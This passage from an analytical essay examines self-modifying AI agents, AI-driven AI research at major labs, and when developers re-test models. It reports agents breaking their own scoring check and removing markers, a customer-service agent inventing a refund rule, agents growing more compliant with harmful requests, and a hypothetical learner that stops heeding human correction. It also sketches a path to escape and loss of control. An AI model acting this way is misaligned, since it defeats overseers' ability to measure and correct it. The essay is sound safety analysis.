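These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Mao and colleagues wrote the malicious tasks around failure patterns that an automated attacker had already found, and all the agents used the same underlying model. But the experiment shows that the stored skills carried the harm between sessions, because nothing else persisted. *MemEvoBench* (2026) similarly reports that attacks succeeded much less often once the researchers removed the altered memory.

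### Lost caution or new ability

Most of these results would fail the first test for an emergent capability, which is whether the starting system lacked the ability. The model that refused 99.4 percent of requests for malicious code could very probably already write some of it, because three rounds of notes on repairing software would not teach it to write malware. To measure the ability, evaluators would have to test a copy of the starting model that they had trained not to refuse, because a low rate of successful attacks on the normal model mostly reflects its unwillingness to comply.

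Part of the change does come from competence. Zhao and colleagues examined individual cases in which stored lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household setting, between 18 and 39 percent of these cases, depending on the model, came from lessons that repaired the output format. The agent had previously done no harm because it could not write a valid action. The same kind of repair explains much of the improvement in *Hyperagents*, but here it allows the agent to carry out a harmful task.

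The customer-service agent acquired a new rule about refunds that nobody had taught it. The rule was a sensible response to a flawed measure, since the ratings rewarded pleasing the customer at the company's expense. The agent that removed the markers was also responding sensibly to a flawed measure. Neither case required abilities beyond those of the starting system.

For safety, though, a change in willingness can matter as much as a new ability. A developer may decide that a model capable of something dangerous can be released because it reliably refuses to do it. If the model no longer reliably refuses after a few rounds of self-modification, the original test no longer supports the decision to release it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that evidence of capability does not show that an agent is safe. Rising benchmark scores would have looked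 the same whether the agent still refused or had stopped.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own work

The largest loops in which AI helps to build AI are inside companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they could produce four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

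In one fixed test, Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The task resembles AlphaEvolve's program searches in that people set the goal and the correctness check in advance.

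In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They chose their own experiments and recovered 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. This took 800 hours of combined agent time and about \$18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had recovered 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules for the agents, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

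Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing what to work on. To measure progress, staff collected 129 moments from sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview. The increase is more informative than the 64 percent itself, which doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because the set included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

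In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was "leading" 26 percent of its model research and development. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, with people still supervising, according to the Associated Press story *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", a system for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

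If the 26 percent of the work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go $1/(1-0.26) \approx 1.35$ times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people have to supervise it and the experiments still need computers.

Outside experts disagree about how new this is. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that for years developers have used one generation of models to write code for the next. He thinks earlier attempts to have AI models improve AI systems brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks the companies are now much closer to such leaps. The published figures are consistent with either view because they measure how much of the work AI does,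 not whether the work is of a new kind.

### Too many causes at once

Researchers can't isolate the effect of self-modification by studying a company's development loop, because almost everything else changes too. Between one Claude model and the next, Anthropic buys more computing power, collects new data, hires people and adopts ideas from other laboratories. Its staff also decide which of Claude's suggestions to use.

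Suppose that models improve twice as much this year as last year, and that the laboratory has three times as much computing power. How much of the acceleration came from AI assistance depends on an assumption about computing power:

| If progress grows with | Effect of three times the computing power | Left for AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| the fourth root of computing power | 1.32 times | 1.52 times |
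| the square root | 1.73 times | 1.15 times |
| the power 0.63 | 2.00 times | none |

All three rows fit the same observation. The table also leaves out new staff and better data, and including them would lower the figures in the last column further. To measure AI's contribution, a laboratory could give matched teams the same computing power and assign each team this year's model, last year's model or no model. The laboratory would then learn how much AI speeds up research, but not whether the accumulated changes had produced an ability that people wouldn't have built on their own.

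Laboratories are also bad places to look for emergent capabilities in the strict sense, because they deliberately train their models to become more capable in general. But a company's loop is safer in one respect than a long run of a self-modifying agent. Each new model comes from a separate large training run, so the company has an obvious point at which to test it, while an agent that rewrites its own tools every few hours has none.

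### When developers test again

The large developers have published frameworks listing the dangerous abilities they test for and what they do if a model comes close to a threshold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared the rules on timing in the versions they found in August 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 ties assessments to the end of a model's post-training, the stage that follows general training on text. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 ties them to a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute" or six months of accumulated improvements after training. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 covers any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including important ones that only OpenAI's staff use.

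All three developers know that scaffolds matter. Google DeepMind and OpenAI test their models with strong scaffolds, and OpenAI describes any single test result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Anthropic acknowledges that the science of evaluation isn't mature enough to determine how large a safety margin a model needs.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues object that if an agent can become more capable by rewriting its scaffold, it can do so between two assessments, without any training that would prompt another assessment. A safety margin doesn't solve this, because setting one requires knowing in advance how much scaffold changes could add to the model's abilities. OpenAI's rule comes closest to covering the problem, but it depends on the company's judgement, and a long series of small gains might never look like a substantial advance.

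Anthropic's six-month limit would eventually catch a slow run if changes to a scaffold count as improvements after training. But at the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace of 80 rounds in two weeks, a run could complete about 1,040 rounds in those six months.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues would have auditors check the scaffold as well as the weights, to see whether it is gaining new kinds of tools, tests or ways of dividing up tasks. To do this, auditors need a complete list of what the scaffold contains. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, already records the scaffold at the start of a test in a form that can be compared between versions, but it does not record whether the agent's reach grew during the test.

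They admit that their check would produce false alarms. An agent can keep adding tools while its gains shrink to nothing, so a growing scaffold is a reason to test again, not a sign of danger. They also have no firm rule for what counts as growth. Writing a test for existing code is ordinary work, but once the agent can run that test, it can check fixes that it could not check before, so the check, taken literally, might flag nearly every coding agent within an hour.

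That seems a serious practical problem but not a fatal one. A developer could run a small set of tests after every 50 accepted changes, say, and a full assessment if the results change. With about 1,040 rounds in six months and half of the changes accepted, the developer would run the small set about ten times. The argument's larger weakness is its assumption that scaffold changes can extend what a frozen model can do, which the experiment proposed by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues has yet to test.

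New tests should also cover more than dangerous skills. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes misevolution through memory and tools in its assessment of uncontrolled AI research, and compares changed agents with unchanged ones. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang and colleagues propose measuring "teachability", or whether people can still correct a system after it has modified itself. They imagine a learner that responds to both task rewards and human correction, but gradually gives the correction less weight. It would keep doing its tasks well and pass ordinary tests, so the problem would appear only when someone tried to change its behaviour. Their support for the proposal is theoretical apart from a small simulation. To test teachability, evaluators would give an early and a late version of a system the same corrections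 and compare how much each one changes, including on tasks the corrections did not mention.

### From a late capability to severe harm

For a capability that emerges late in a run to cause a catastrophe, several things would have to happen in sequence:

1. The run produces a dangerous ability that the starting system lacked.
2. Nobody notices, because the next assessment is months away, the tests don't cover the ability, or the agent's changes have broken them.
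3. The agent can act outside the test environment, because it escapes or because its developer puts it to work.
4. It uses the ability harmfully, at someone's request or in pursuit of a badly chosen goal.
5. Other safeguards fail to stop it before the damage is severe.

The first step has the least evidence. No published run of a self-modifying agent has passed all five tests for an emergent capability, and none has produced a dangerous ability that the starting model clearly lacked. The closest analogies, such as box riding in hide-and-seek and citrate use in bacteria, come from systems that worked very differently.

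There is better evidence for the second step. After two modifications, an agent broke the check that was supposed to score it. The customer-service agent changed between two tests only ten rounds apart. The third step depends on developers' decisions. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes with time limits, but companies build agents to use them.

The misevolution studies, which bear on the fourth step, found that agents often become more willing to carry out harmful requests as they learn, and that they can repeat a harmful procedure without being asked. But the harm in these experiments was small or simulated, and most of it began with a person's harmful request. Stopping the harmful action may not be enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that blocking one action usually leaves in place the memory or workflow that led to it, so the agent may try again later.

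Anthropic describes a version of this path in which no single round looks alarming. In its scenario of full recursive self-improvement, quoted by The Decoder, rare cases of misalignment compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.1 percent of its tasks and each round raises that rate by a hundredth of its current value. After 80 rounds the rate is 0.22 percent, and an evaluator setting 1,000 tasks would expect about two failures instead of one. After 500 rounds it is about 14 percent. Nobody has observed steady growth of this kind. In Zhao and colleagues' household experiments, most of the increase came early and then levelled off, a pattern that would be much easier to catch.

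A dangerous ability also doesn't have to be new to start the sequence at the second step. A weak scaffold or a habit of refusing may hide the ability at round 1. If the run removes that obstacle, the remaining steps are the same as for an emergent capability. There is much stronger evidence that runs can uncover hidden abilities than that they create dangerous ones from nothing.
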